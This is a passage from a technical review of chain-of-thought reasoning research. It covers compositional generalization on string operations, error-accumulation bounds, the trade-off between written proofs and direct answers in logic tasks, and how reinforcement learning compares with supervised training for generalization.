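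Many of the failures were easy to repair. Fine-tuning with new data at a share of just 0.00015 was enough for the small model to generalize quickly to unseen operations and combinations. If that share refers to the full set of strings, it amounts to about 70 examples. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly enlarges what counts as in distribution. But 70 examples can't supply the answers for more than 450,000 other strings, so the model must have reused much of what it had already learned. Failures on unseen strings were harder to repair. Accuracy recovered quickly when the test strings were close to the fine-tuning examples, but stayed near its lowest level when they were three edits away.

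### Correct steps with wrong answers, and the reverse

Zhao and colleagues also scored the written steps and the final answers separately. When a model had trained on three of the four combinations and the missing one repeated an operation (rotating twice or shifting twice), its steps were correct but its answers were wrong.

The opposite happened when a model trained to rotate and then shift was asked to shift first. The two operations commute, so either order gives the same result. Starting from APPL, the model should have written PPLA as its intermediate step. It wrote NCCY instead and still reached the correct answer, CCYN. Zhao and colleagues call such traces unfaithful. But a trace is usually called faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and this one may well do so, because the model probably did rotate first.

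Some correct answers were coincidences. Rotating ANAN and shifting it both give NANA, so the model is correct whichever operation it applies. Twenty-six strings, or 0.006% of the total, have this property, and they could account for the entire 0.01% accuracy on new combinations.

To exclude results that depend on commuting, the researchers added a third operation, reversing the string. Shifting APPL and then reversing it gives ALPP, while the opposite order gives PPAL. A model trained on one order scored 0% on the other, for both traces and answers. Models trained on three of the four combinations of shift and reversal did slightly better on the fourth:

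| Missing combination | Correct traces | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shift twice | 6.66% | 10.25% |
| Reverse twice | 100% | 9.19% |

During fine-tuning on new strings, a model could also learn to give correct answers before it learned to write correct steps, or the reverse.

### What the training data left open

One published failure suggests a simpler explanation than an inability to reason. A model trained only on rotating and then shifting had to rotate HUSP twice. Its only mistake was to write F2 instead of F1 as the remaining label after rotating HUSP to UHFC. It then shifted UHFC to HFCU, as F2 requires. Every training problem had the labels F1 and F2 in that order, so a model could solve all of them without reading the labels.

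Training on three combinations leaves a smaller gap. If the missing problem is to rotate twice, the training data contain each operation in each position, but F1 in first position is always followed by F2. A model that learns this regularity as a shortcut makes no mistakes in training but fails when it has to rotate twice. The model could do without the shortcut, because the problems that begin with a shift teach it to rotate whatever string is next to the label F1, so the last step of the test problem is familiar by itself.

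So a model can fail on new combinations even when each step is familiar. To succeed, it must base each step on the current string and label rather than on patterns in the whole question, and training on so few combinations does little to encourage this.

The models were bound to fail on new operations. If F1 never occurs in training, a model has no way to learn that it means a rotation by 13 places. Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, criticises the paper for not comparing its models with people, who also tend to reason badly outside their own field. The comparison would have been revealing for this test, because a person given the same examples would fail too. A model trained from scratch on the letters A to M has the same problem when it has to rotate N to Z, because it has no other way to learn the order of the alphabet. Shifting positions is a fairer test, because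 the rule doesn't depend on which letters are in the string.

### Why other models succeeded on new combinations

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues had run a very similar experiment two years earlier, in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023), and got the opposite result. They also trained models from scratch on operations that replace symbols or rearrange positions. In the main test, each problem applied five replacement operations in a row to a string of six symbols. Each step had its own four operations, plus one that changes nothing, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations.

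After training on 30 to 100 of the 3,125 combinations of string operations, models that wrote out the intermediate strings solved the rest almost perfectly. Models trained only on single operations did not generalize to combinations, but they did when ten combinations were added to their training data. Models that answered directly failed even after training on 2,000 combinations. They did generalize in a simpler test, where each problem paired one of 25 replacements with one of 25 rearrangements and the models trained on 250 of the 625 pairs.

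Ramesh and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of a network's layers, an explanation similar to the one for the two-fact questions. Without written steps, a network that can apply F and then G may be unable to apply G and then F, unless it has learned copies of both in several layers. A network that writes out its steps needs only one copy of each.

The results agree with DataAlchemy's where the designs overlap. Ramesh's models also failed when operations appeared in unfamiliar positions, unless the training data included some examples of operations outside their usual positions. Even then, the models generalized only partly.

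| Experiment | Operations | Combinations in training | Trace lists remaining operations? | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataAlchemy, small GPT-2 | 2 | 3 of 4 | Yes | 0.01% |
| Ramesh and colleagues, 12-layer model | 21 | 30–100 of 3,125 | No | Almost perfect |
| Atom-Task, Qwen3-4B | 5 | Three-step chains, 125 possible | Yes | 79% on nine-step chains |

The clearest difference is the variety of combinations. A model trained on three combinations can learn which label follows which, but with dozens, such rules stop working and applying the operations one at a time becomes the simplest way to fit the data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), which used a different set-up, also found that models combined skills better when their training data contained more varied combinations. One could test this explanation in DataAlchemy by adding operations and leaving everything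 else the same, since it allows rotations and shifts of any size.

A lack of explicit state can't be the reason. DataAlchemy's traces contain the current string and the remaining operation, much like Atom-Task's, and Ramesh's models succeeded without a list of remaining operations.

Model size is not a good explanation either. Goedecke argues that a model of about 600,000 parameters is too small to provide evidence about reasoning, but the current version of the DataAlchemy paper reports the same failures in models of up to 3 billion parameters and in the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model. By contrast, one of Ramesh's successful models had a single layer, and the models Wang and colleagues trained from scratch on path counting and subsequences had six.

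Goedecke also objects that applying fixed operations is computation, not reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or correct a mistake. This objection does limit what DataAlchemy can show about reasoning models, but it applies equally to the artificial tasks on which models succeeded, so it doesn't explain why the results conflict.

Two further differences could matter for the fine-tuned models. Zhao and colleagues trained them for 24,000 updates of 128 examples each, about 3 million examples including repeats, all from a very narrow set of problems. The Atom-Task models learned from only 1,666 three-step problems. Atom-Task also uses labels such as "Rev" and "Dup", whose meanings a model may have partly learned before fine-tuning, whereas it has to learn the meaning of "F1" during fine-tuning.

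Zhao and colleagues show that models trained on this data generalize badly, but they report no results for direct answering, so their experiments can't show whether writing out steps makes generalization worse. Ramesh's experiments and Atom-Task include both kinds of answer, and the models that wrote out steps did much better.

### What the bounds can and cannot show

Zhao and colleagues support their argument with a theorem about the error on test problems. Let B be the largest possible loss, n the number of training examples, and TV the total-variation distance between the training and test distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. The proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

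test risk ≤ average training loss + 2B · TV + B · √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

If a quantity's absolute value never exceeds B, its averages under two distributions differ by at most 2B · TV, which gives the middle term. The last term accounts for the possibility that the training examples are an unrepresentative sample.

This proof holds for any predictor with a bounded loss, including a lookup table or a model that answers directly, so it shows nothing specific to chain of thought. It also gives only an upper bound on the error, and showing that failure must occur would require a lower bound.

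The theorem doesn't limit the error in these experiments. A new combination never occurs in the training distribution, so the total variation distance (TV) is 1 and the middle term of the bound is 2B, twice the largest possible loss. The same is true when models train on three-step Atom-Task problems and are tested on nine-step ones, yet models solved 79% of the nine-step problems.

In a second theorem, Zhao and colleagues prove that the chance of a correct output falls exponentially once a problem is novel enough. They assume that every new letter, operation or combination multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor below 1, and the exponential decline follows directly from that assumption. The threshold for "novel enough" is zero or below, so it has no effect. Ramesh's results suggest that the factor for new combinations can be close to 1 when the training data are varied.

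A more useful approach is to measure the shift for each step separately. Liang and colleagues do this in Corollary 4, an extension of their theorem on adding up the errors of single steps. Suppose step i comes from distribution Qᵢ in training but from Dᵢ in the test problems. Their discrepancy, disc(Dᵢ, Qᵢ), is the largest difference in average loss between the two that any predictor of the type considered could have. The bound becomes

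final risk ≤ (B · k / log 2) × [training losses + sampling terms + disc(D₁, Q₁) + … + disc(D_T, Q_T)]

with k tokens per step and T steps, as before. More training data of the same sort reduces the sampling terms but leaves the discrepancies unchanged. If the single steps are familiar, the discrepancies are zero, however new the combination. A new operation adds a discrepancy each time it occurs.

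Unlike the total-variation bound, this bound distinguishes new combinations from new operations. It is still only an upper bound, and it is as loose as the original theorem. It also depends on how the current state is defined. If the state in DataAlchemy is just the latest string and the remaining label, the final step of rotating twice is familiar. If the state also includes the original question, every step is new because the question contains the new pair of labels F1 and F1. The question was in the small GPT-2's context throughout, and the model's errors suggest that it relied on the question.

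### When training steps are ambiguous or wrong

DataAlchemy's training problems were consistent with more than one rule. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (Yin, Banerjee and Singh, 2025) proves that a similar ambiguity can make training on written steps fail completely. In its task, parity, the input is a row of d bits, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The model isn't told which k bits matter.

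The written solution multiplies the k relevant bits in pairs, then multiplies those products in pairs, and so on, which takes k − 1 products. If all the bits are random, the usual training methods can't learn the task efficiently from questions and answers alone, but earlier work showed that a transformer can learn it from the intermediate products.

Yin and colleagues keep the test bits random but change the training inputs. In a share ρ of the training examples, all bits are random. In the rest, the relevant bits are either all 1 or all −1, and the irrelevant bits are random. This makes the relevant bits easier to spot, which helps when the model is trained to answer directly, and a one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single update. But a model trained on written steps does worse as ρ falls, and it always fails at ρ = 0.

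This is because a model writing out the solution must learn which two earlier values to multiply at each step, as well as which bits matter. When all the relevant bits are equal, the product of any two of them is 1, so a wrong pair fits the training data as well as the right one. A model that picks wrong pairs will count some bits more than once, and its answers on random bits will be wrong.

The design of the comparison favours direct answering. Yin and colleagues give the direct model a fixed function, cos(kπx/2), that converts the average x of the k relevant bits into their product, so the model only has to find those bits. The model that writes steps has a built-in function for multiplying two bits, and must learn how to arrange k − 1 multiplications. The result still shows that written steps can do worse than direct answers under some shifts.

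They also study wrong steps in the training traces. Without any distribution shift, and with enough bits, training succeeds if each step is effectively wrong in fewer than half of the examples ("effectively" because two flipped values in the same product cancel out). But corrupting a single step in half of the examples makes training fail, even though this affects only 1/(2(k − 1)) of all the intermediate values, or 0.8% when 64 bits matter. This is a worst case, as the same number of errors spread evenly over all the steps would in theory do no harm.

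In experiments with 128 bits, 64 of them relevant, the model's loss was higher the further the training inputs were from random. The model did better without a shift than in every condition with one, except when 40% of the values in the first two steps were wrong. The theory allows that error rate, but only for inputs far too long to test. The location of the errors also affected the results more than the theory predicts.

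The parity model, like the small model that Yao and colleagues trained from scratch, can learn the steps only from the traces. Faulty traces affect a model much less if it has already learned the steps.

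## How early mistakes spread, and why long chains can lose to direct answers

Every written step is another chance to make a mistake. If each step has an independent 1% risk of error, a model solves 90% of 10-step problems but only 37% of 100-step problems (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366). Researchers call this error accumulation. Direct answering has no written steps, so on long enough problems it can be more accurate than step-by-step reasoning even if it is only moderately accurate itself.

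Mistakes can also grow. In the chain for 7 × 26, suppose a model gives 7 × 2 = 16 instead of 14 and does the rest correctly. It then calculates 10 × 16 = 160 and 160 + 42 = 202. The correct answer is 182, so an error of 2 has become an error of 20. An error of 2 in the third step, 7 × 6 = 44, would have changed the answer by only 2, because no later step multiplies it.

### Checking and backtracking

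The 37% figure holds only if the model never corrects a mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that a chain without backtracking is correct only if every step is, whereas backtracking lets a later step correct an earlier one. If the model corrects half of its mistakes, its success rate on 100-step problems rises from 37% to 61%, and if it corrects nine in ten, the rate rises to 90%.

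It is unclear how often models correct their own mistakes. Hu and colleagues report conflicting findings, including one study in which reflection mostly confirmed the model's first answer, though training on traces that contained reflection made that first answer more accurate. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents, describes a comparison of three models that tried to correct themselves without outside feedback. GPT-3.5, which was right 66% of the time, fixed 26.8% of its errors. The strongest model was right 94% of the time but fixed only 16.7% of its errors, perhaps because they were on harder problems.

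Many mistakes survive because the model builds on them. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined 484 wrong solutions to mathematics problems and classified 89% as cases where the model made an early mistake and then rationalised it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) inserted errors into the record of a model's earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. This happened in larger models too, but not in Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, so errors don't always spread this way.

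Long traces with a lot of backtracking are often wrong. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) examined 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B on AIME problems. Isolated early repairs often occurred in correct solutions, while wrong solutions more often had clusters of backtracking near the end. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), choosing the shortest of several attempts at the same question, instead of a random one, raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 2.2 to 15.7 points. Neither result shows that length causes errors, since a model that is already stuck tends to write more.

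### When small errors stay small

Zhang and colleagues use a mismatch term to analyse how errors spread. This term is the part of the final error that arises because earlier mistakes led to the wrong last question. Their "no-free-lunch" theorem proves that it can be large even when a model is very accurate. They construct models whose answer to every possible question is as close to correct as one likes, and which answer the correct last question perfectly, but whose chains still end with the largest possible loss.

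This can happen if any one of three things is unstable, even if the other two are stable. The model may give very different answers to two nearly identical questions. The recipe that produces the next question may turn a small difference into a large one, as rounding does near 0.5. Or the loss may penalise a tiny error in the final answer as heavily as a huge one.

If all three are stable, Zhang and colleagues can bound the damage. Suppose that a change in a question changes the model's answer by at most φ times as much, and that changes in earlier questions and answers change the next question by at most δ times the largest of them. Let λ be the corresponding constant for the loss, and d the largest distance between the model's answer and the correct one on any question. For a chain of K steps,

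mismatch risk ≤ (λφδ / 2) · α · d

If φ is at least 1 or δ is at most 1, the amplification factor α is

α = 1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)^(K−2)

Each term is an error from one step, multiplied by φδ every time it passes through another question and answer. The product φδ therefore determines whether the total stays bounded, grows linearly or grows exponentially:

| φδ | α for 11 steps | α for 21 steps | Growth |
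|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Bounded |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | Linear |
| 1.5 | 113 | 6,649 | Exponential |

In the remaining case, where φ is below 1 and δ is above 1, errors can grow exponentially even if φδ is below 1. This is because a recipe can build a new question from an earlier question, bypassing the model's answer, which would have shrunk the error. With φ = 0.4 and δ = 2, φδ is 0.8, but α is 2^(K−2), or 512 for 11 steps.

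Zhang and colleagues prove that this bound is the best possible in terms of these constants, since some chain reaches it for every combination of them. It is still a worst case, and d depends on the single worst answer the model would give to any question. The bound is also uninformative when answers are either right or wrong. If the distance between two different answers is always 1, a single wrong answer anywhere makes d equal to 1, and the bound on the error rate is then 100%. The bound is more useful for numerical estimates, which can be slightly wrong. The analysis also assumes a fixed number of steps and no randomness in the model's output.

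### Depth and breadth in logic proofs

*Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) compares written steps with direct answers on problems longer than those in training. Its dataset, PITA, has over 23 million statements in propositional logic, which combines variables with words such as "and", "or" and "implies". A statement counts as true if it holds whichever of its variables are true, so "p implies (p or q)" is true and "p implies q" is false.

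Each statement comes with a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The proof lists each command and the state it leads to. A search program generated the proofs by trying options in a fixed order, and each proof includes the program's dead ends and backtracking. For a false statement, the proof shows every option failing. The researchers trained one version of each model to write the proof and then a verdict, and another to give only the verdict.

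A task's depth is the number of distinct proof states on the way to the verdict, including those in dead ends. Its breadth is the number of distinct statements of a given size, where statements count as the same if they differ only in variable names or in the order or grouping of terms joined by "and" or "or". The dataset has four splits. The average length in the table is the total number of tokens divided by the number of statements.

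| Split | Statements | Number | Average length in tokens | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Any mix of "and", "or" and "implies" | 3.6 million | 390 | Broad, shallow |
| Imply | Only "implies" | 11 million | 1,050 | Broad, shallow |
| Or | "p implies (q₁ or q₂ or …)", true if p is one of the q's | 8.7 million | 9,000 | Narrow, deep |
| Pigeonhole | If each pigeon is in one of certain holes, some pair shares a hole | 51,000 | 20,000 | Narrow, deepest |

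In each split, the models were trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested on statements with longer proofs. Both versions were accurate on new statements with proofs in the training range. The next table shows results on the statements with longer proofs for Qwen2.5-Coder, using the 7-billion-parameter model for the pigeonhole split and the 32-billion-parameter model for the others. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on true statements and the accuracy on false ones. It is given as a range for written proofs because the saved results don't show which unfinished attempts were on true statements.

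| Split | Direct | Written proof | Proofs with no verdict | Direct, balanced | Written proof, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% | 79.7% | 87.9–88.9% |
| Imply | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% | 59.1% | 66.6–69.6% |
| Or | 100% | 96.6% | 3.0% | 100% | 96.2–97.1% |
| Pigeonhole | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% | 90.5% | 33.8–59.4% |

Tong and colleagues report that writing a proof helped on the broad, shallow splits but hurt on the narrow, deep ones, by up to 50 points on the pigeonhole split. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models showed the same reversal. The harm on the deep splits is surprising because one would expect written steps to help most on problems that need many of them.

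The balanced figures change the size of some gaps. In the Imply split, 99% of the training statements were true but only 14% of the test statements were. The direct model had apparently learned to answer "true" most of the time, since it classified 91% of the true statements correctly but only 27% of the false ones. Balancing reduces the advantage of written proofs from 42 points to between 7 and 11. In the pigeonhole split, the direct model could distinguish true statements from false ones, classifying all of the true ones and 81% of the false ones correctly. Its overall accuracy of 83.4% was still lower than always answering "false" would have achieved, because 87% of the test statements were false.

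The models that wrote proofs also learned from far more text. To test whether this explained their advantage, Tong and colleagues took models already trained on proofs and trained them further on either verdicts alone or proofs, using about the same number of additional tokens for each. The reversal remained. On the Full split, median accuracy was 69% for verdicts alone and 82% for proofs, so learning from proofs was not enough and the model had to write one. On the pigeonhole split, a much smaller model scored 48% with verdicts alone and 2% with proofs, but the results varied widely between runs.

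### Why the long proofs failed

About half of the attempts at pigeonhole proofs ended without a verdict and counted as wrong. The proof-writing models generally made fewer ordinary errors, and on this split they gave a wrong verdict in about 14% of attempts, compared with 17% for direct answering. But only about 72% of the verdicts they gave were correct, compared with 83% for the direct model. Failure to finish therefore accounts for the largest part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

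Some of these attempts may simply have reached the token limit, since the researchers stopped each one at about 32,000 tokens. The average pigeonhole example is about 20,000 tokens long, and the test examples came from the longer half.

The difficulty of the problems without a proof also matters. The pigeonhole split contains only 36 underlying sets of conditions, which the researchers turned into 51,000 statements by adding brackets in every possible way. Moving the brackets changes the proof but never changes whether the statement is true, so a direct model could learn which sets of conditions are true and ignore the brackets. In the Or split, a direct model only has to check whether p appears in the list, which attention can do without going through the items one by one. Depth measures the length of the proof, and there may be a much shorter way to reach the answer.

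This would explain why Atom-Task gave the opposite result. Applying nine operations in a row to a string has no obvious shortcut, and the traces were also much shorter than the pigeonhole proofs. Long chains seem most likely to do worse than direct answers when the problem has a simple direct solution that the model can learn from the training data.

Tong and colleagues also used Lean to check 100 traces per split from 7-billion-parameter models. On the Imply split, 59 verdicts were correct, but only 23 of those had traces with no invalid steps. The model called 37 statements true but had proved only one of them. On the pigeonhole split, 48 verdicts were correct, and 30 of those had sound traces. The models often wrote many valid steps before the first mistake.

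The study has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Its traces are formal proofs, which differ from ordinary written reasoning, and the models copied a fixed style of proof instead of developing their own through reinforcement learning. Each problem has only two possible answers, and length is only one kind of distribution shift. The splits also differ in vocabulary, syntax and trace length, so the results don't isolate the effect of depth and breadth.

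### The same reversal in a simpler task

To test whether the reversal was limited to logic proofs, Tong and colleagues built a task based on transitive inference: if X implies Y and Y implies Z, then X implies Z. The symbols form B separate branches (the task's breadth) of D symbols each (its depth), and each symbol implies all the later ones in its branch. The model is given two symbols and predicts whether the first implies the second. It trains on pairs that are close together and is tested on pairs further apart.

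Both models were single-layer transformers. One answered directly, while the other first listed every symbol in the second symbol's branch. As the number of branches (B) grew, the direct model's accuracy on distant pairs fell roughly in proportion to 1/B², but the other model's accuracy stayed high.

This is because every false pair in this task combines symbols from different branches. With more branches, each symbol appears in false pairs with more partners, which pushes the direct model towards answering "false". Nearly all its errors were true pairs that it rejected. When the full list is written out, a distant pair produces the same collection of symbols as some close pair, in a different order. The model has no information about order, so if it is perfect on the training pairs, it must also be perfect on the distant ones.

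Depth had the opposite effect. The greatest depth at which the model could still learn the training pairs grew in proportion to the network's width H for direct answering, but only to √H with traces. Making the network four times as wide therefore allowed four times the depth for direct answering and twice the depth with traces. With traces, the model averages over all the symbols in its context and has to detect that the first symbol occurs twice, which is difficult in a long list because one repetition hardly changes the average.

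The mathematical analysis assumes a correct trace, so this disadvantage of length is separate from error accumulation. The disadvantage depends on the design, though. The model generalized much worse when it stopped its list as soon as it found the first symbol. The theory also has no equivalent of the unfinished proofs in PITA. Tong and colleagues therefore treat the task as evidence that the reversal can occur elsewhere, but don't claim that it explains their language models.

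### Do later steps become less reliable?

The simplest model of error accumulation gives every step the same chance of failing. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that later steps fail more often, because the model's attention becomes less able to pick out the current state as the text grows. They propose that the error rate on step i is

ε(i) = ε₀ + γ · i / L

where ε₀ is a baseline, γ is the rate at which attention degrades and L is the number of steps over which it remains usable. The chance of completing m steps without error is then at most

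exp(−m · ε₀ − γ · m(m + 1) / 2L)

GPT-4o's estimated error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. The bound therefore falls to 50% after about 22 steps, compared with about 35 if the error rate stayed at 2%.

Guo and colleagues call the depth at which accuracy falls to 50% the deterministic horizon. In their main test, the model rearranges a list by swapping neighbouring items, and depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves the puzzle. Across twelve models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, the horizon was between 19 and 31 swaps. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy with its own written reasoning and with access to a program that solves the puzzle.

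| Swaps needed | Written reasoning | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 87.5% | 94.2% |
| 11–20 | 64.5% | 93.8% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 92.1% |
| 31–40 | 25.8% | 89.4% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% | 86.7% |
| More than 50 | 6.6% | 82.3% |

A statistical test rejected a constant error rate. The error rate was also 2.87 times as high after a wrong step (8.9%) as after a correct one (3.1%). This could mean that errors cause more errors, or just that some traces are more error-prone throughout.

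The rival explanation, from *When More Is Less* by Yuyang Wu and colleagues, is based on the difficulty of each step. In its simplest version, a model of capability M that solves a problem of difficulty T in N steps has an error rate of T/(NM) per step. Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances for error. If T/M is 0.5 and every step also carries a fixed 1% risk of error, the success rate is 50% with one step, 56% with four and 37% with fifty, so accuracy first rises with length and then falls. Both this paper and *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) predict that the best length is shorter for more capable models. On this account, chains fail when they are longer than the problem requires, while Guo and colleagues argue that length itself makes each step less reliable.

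Guo and colleagues tried to distinguish the two explanations by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 solutions of the optimal length. They expected accuracy to rise by less than 3 points if attention was the limit and by at least 5 if it was not. On puzzles needing more than 20 swaps, it rose by only 0.9 points. But the 5-point threshold was their own extrapolation, not a prediction by Wu and colleagues. They also tested only one small model on one training set. Encouraging models to reason for longer added only about 1 point, but the rival explanation gives no reason to expect that it would help.

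The evidence for the attention mechanism is also indirect. Attention became more spread out as traces grew, and accuracy was lower where attention was more spread out, with correlations of about −0.7. But attention spread and accuracy both change with depth, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The researchers calculate that the measured spread explains only about 11% of the increase in error that their model requires. They attribute the rest to a loss of attention to the important tokens, which they did not measure.

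Training also strongly affects how reliable the steps are. With the same architecture, the Atom-Task accuracies on nine-step problems imply an error rate of about 15% per step after training on single operations, but only 1.1% after training on three- and five-step chains. But these chains are shorter than the horizon, so they don't rule out a limit at longer lengths.

Guo and colleagues found that written reasoning becomes unreliable on long problems and that a solver does far better. They did not test direct answering, so their results don't show whether a model would do better by skipping the steps. For most of these puzzles it probably would not, because the answer is itself a long list of swaps.

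## Reasoning learned by reinforcement, and what leading models now show

Most of the experiments so far trained small models to copy traces that researchers had written or generated with a program. In reinforcement learning, the model has no example steps to copy, so those results may not apply.

### What a reward for the final answer can teach

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves for one task that rewarding correct final answers alone can teach a model to work step by step, provided the training problems include enough simple ones.

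The task has two separate chains of n points, with an arrow from each point to the next. The prompt lists all the arrows in arbitrary order and then gives a starting point. The model must name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. It writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain. The reward depends only on this final point, and is 1 if it is the right end and 0 otherwise.

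Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this task for every n by answering in a single step. A model that writes out its steps can succeed by following the arrows, but it could also wander back and forth in its own chain for thousands of steps and still finish at the right end. The theorem shows that training leads to the efficient method, following the arrows.

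The proof concerns a simplified one-layer transformer that starts with a weak preference for moving forwards rather than backwards. Call any move to a point that isn't a neighbour a long jump. After a long jump, the model is equally likely to finish at either end, so its chance of success is

S = (1 − h) · s + h / 2

where h is the probability of at least one long jump and s is the chance of success without any. In a simplified version, the model moves one step forward with probability p and otherwise makes a long jump. From k steps away, it then succeeds with probability (1 + pᵏ)/2.

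| Steps to the end | Success if p = 0.6 | Success if p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.0% | 74.5% |
| 5 | 53.9% | 58.4% |
| 20 | 50.002% | 50.04% |

When a model starts near the end of the chain, getting better at single steps noticeably increases its reward. When it starts 20 steps away, almost every attempt includes a long jump, so the result is close to chance whatever the model does, and training has almost nothing to reinforce. Because the model treats all points alike, what it learns near the end also works further away.

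Suppose a share c of the training problems start within a fixed number of steps of the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that after a training time of order n²/(cε²), each step is a correct forward step with probability at least 1 − ε, however far the test problem starts from the end. If every training problem instead needs at least a fixed fraction of n steps, the model's behaviour barely changes until training time is exponential in n. The first result also assumes that the training data contain no problems of intermediate difficulty, but experiments that included such problems succeeded too.

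This guarantee applies to single steps, so errors still accumulate. A 90% success rate on 100 steps requires an ε of about 0.1%. The bound on training time grows with 1/ε², so it is 100 times as large as for an ε of 1%.

The researchers trained a one-layer model on chains of 12 points, always starting at most four steps from the end. It solved every test problem, including those that needed up to 11 steps, by following the arrows. This is a clear but easy case of length generalization from reward alone. Every training prompt contained two full chains, so the test problems required more steps but not longer inputs. The model also received no information about token order, which made it hard to learn the kind of position-based shortcuts that the DataAlchemy models probably learned.

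The researchers then turned to existing language models and a harder task, which was to find the value of one variable in a system of equations that defines variables in terms of each other. A problem's difficulty level is roughly the amount of reasoning it needs. The table shows accuracy on the hardest problems, which were level 15 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and level 20 for a small model that had already learned from traces of easier problems.

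| Model | Levels in reinforcement learning | Accuracy on hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15 only | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1–15 | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1–10 | 91.6% |
| Small model | 20 only | 43.2% |
| Small model | 1–20 | 84.8% |
| Small model | 1–17 | 78.7% |

Training on exactly the kind of problem in the test gave the worst results. Qwen did much better after training on levels 1 to 10, even though none of those problems were as hard as the ones in the test. Simple problems still helped substantially when the researchers held constant the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the training budget, so variety alone doesn't explain the improvement. But training only on very simple problems also failed, unlike in the one-layer model.

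The theorem assumes that the model already takes correct steps more often than backward ones. Reward strengthens this tendency but doesn't create it. On this account, reinforcement learning, like training on traces, requires the model to have some grasp of the single steps before it can apply them to longer problems.

### Reinforcement learning against supervised training

Many researchers believe that reinforcement learning generalizes better than supervised training on example solutions. The best-known evidence comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then tested it under different rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model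 gave compass directions in training but had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. The table shows performance under the new rules.

| Task | Before | After reinforcement | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

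The collapse in navigation seems to have happened because the model did not change the form of its answers. A model that keeps writing "north" when the permitted answers are "left" and "right" will be wrong every time, even if its route is correct. In the card game, reinforcement learning raised scores by only 3 to 3.5 points. It also started from a model that had already had some supervised training, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilise the output format, and the model could revise its answers after feedback from a checking program.

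Results from 2026 are mixed. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared reinforcement and supervised training from the same starting model and on the same data. The reinforcement-trained models did well across domains, while the supervised ones sometimes lost general abilities. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a study of finding the best explanation for a set of facts, reports that reinforcement beat supervised training on every held-out task for Qwen3-4B and on 9 of 11 for a second model. But in *DeReason* (2026), reinforcement did worse than supervised training on the same general science problems, even with more data. *DeReason* attributes this to small base models rarely finding a good line of reasoning by themselves. That fits Ran-Milo's theorem, because training can't reinforce reasoning that the model almost never produces.

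One reason for the disagreement is that reinforcement learning and supervised training usually don't get the same amount of data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B wrote eight solutions to each mathematics problem during reinforcement learning, whereas a typical supervised comparison uses one correct solution per problem. Supervised training on one solution per problem matched reinforcement learning in mathematics but did worse on general reasoning. Training on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as the reinforcement run had produced, almost closed that gap. Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions, to match the run's total, closed it completely.

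The number of different approaches in the data may explain this. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the approach in each solution and found 138 approaches, most of them rare. Larger training sets included more of the rare approaches, and models trained on them used those approaches more often on unfamiliar tasks. In earlier experiments with string operations, variety in the training data also mattered a lot.

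However, the best supervised training set here still depended on reinforcement learning, because 90% of its solutions came from the reinforcement-trained model. The other 10% came from a larger model, Qwen3-14B.

Some of the differences on general tasks may also have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, an exam where most questions have ten options, the reinforcement-trained model scored 45.7%, while a model trained on single solutions from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%. Guessing would give around 10%, so the second model probably wrote its answers in a format that the scoring program couldn't read.

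The length of training also matters. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that one pass through 20,000 mathematics problems with long traces produced large gains in mathematics but small gains or losses elsewhere, as the survey by Hu and colleagues would suggest. When training continued for eight passes, accuracy on several other tasks first fell, then recovered and ended above its starting level. With the same number of training updates, seeing 2,500 problems eight times gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while seeing 20,000 problems once gave 46.8%.

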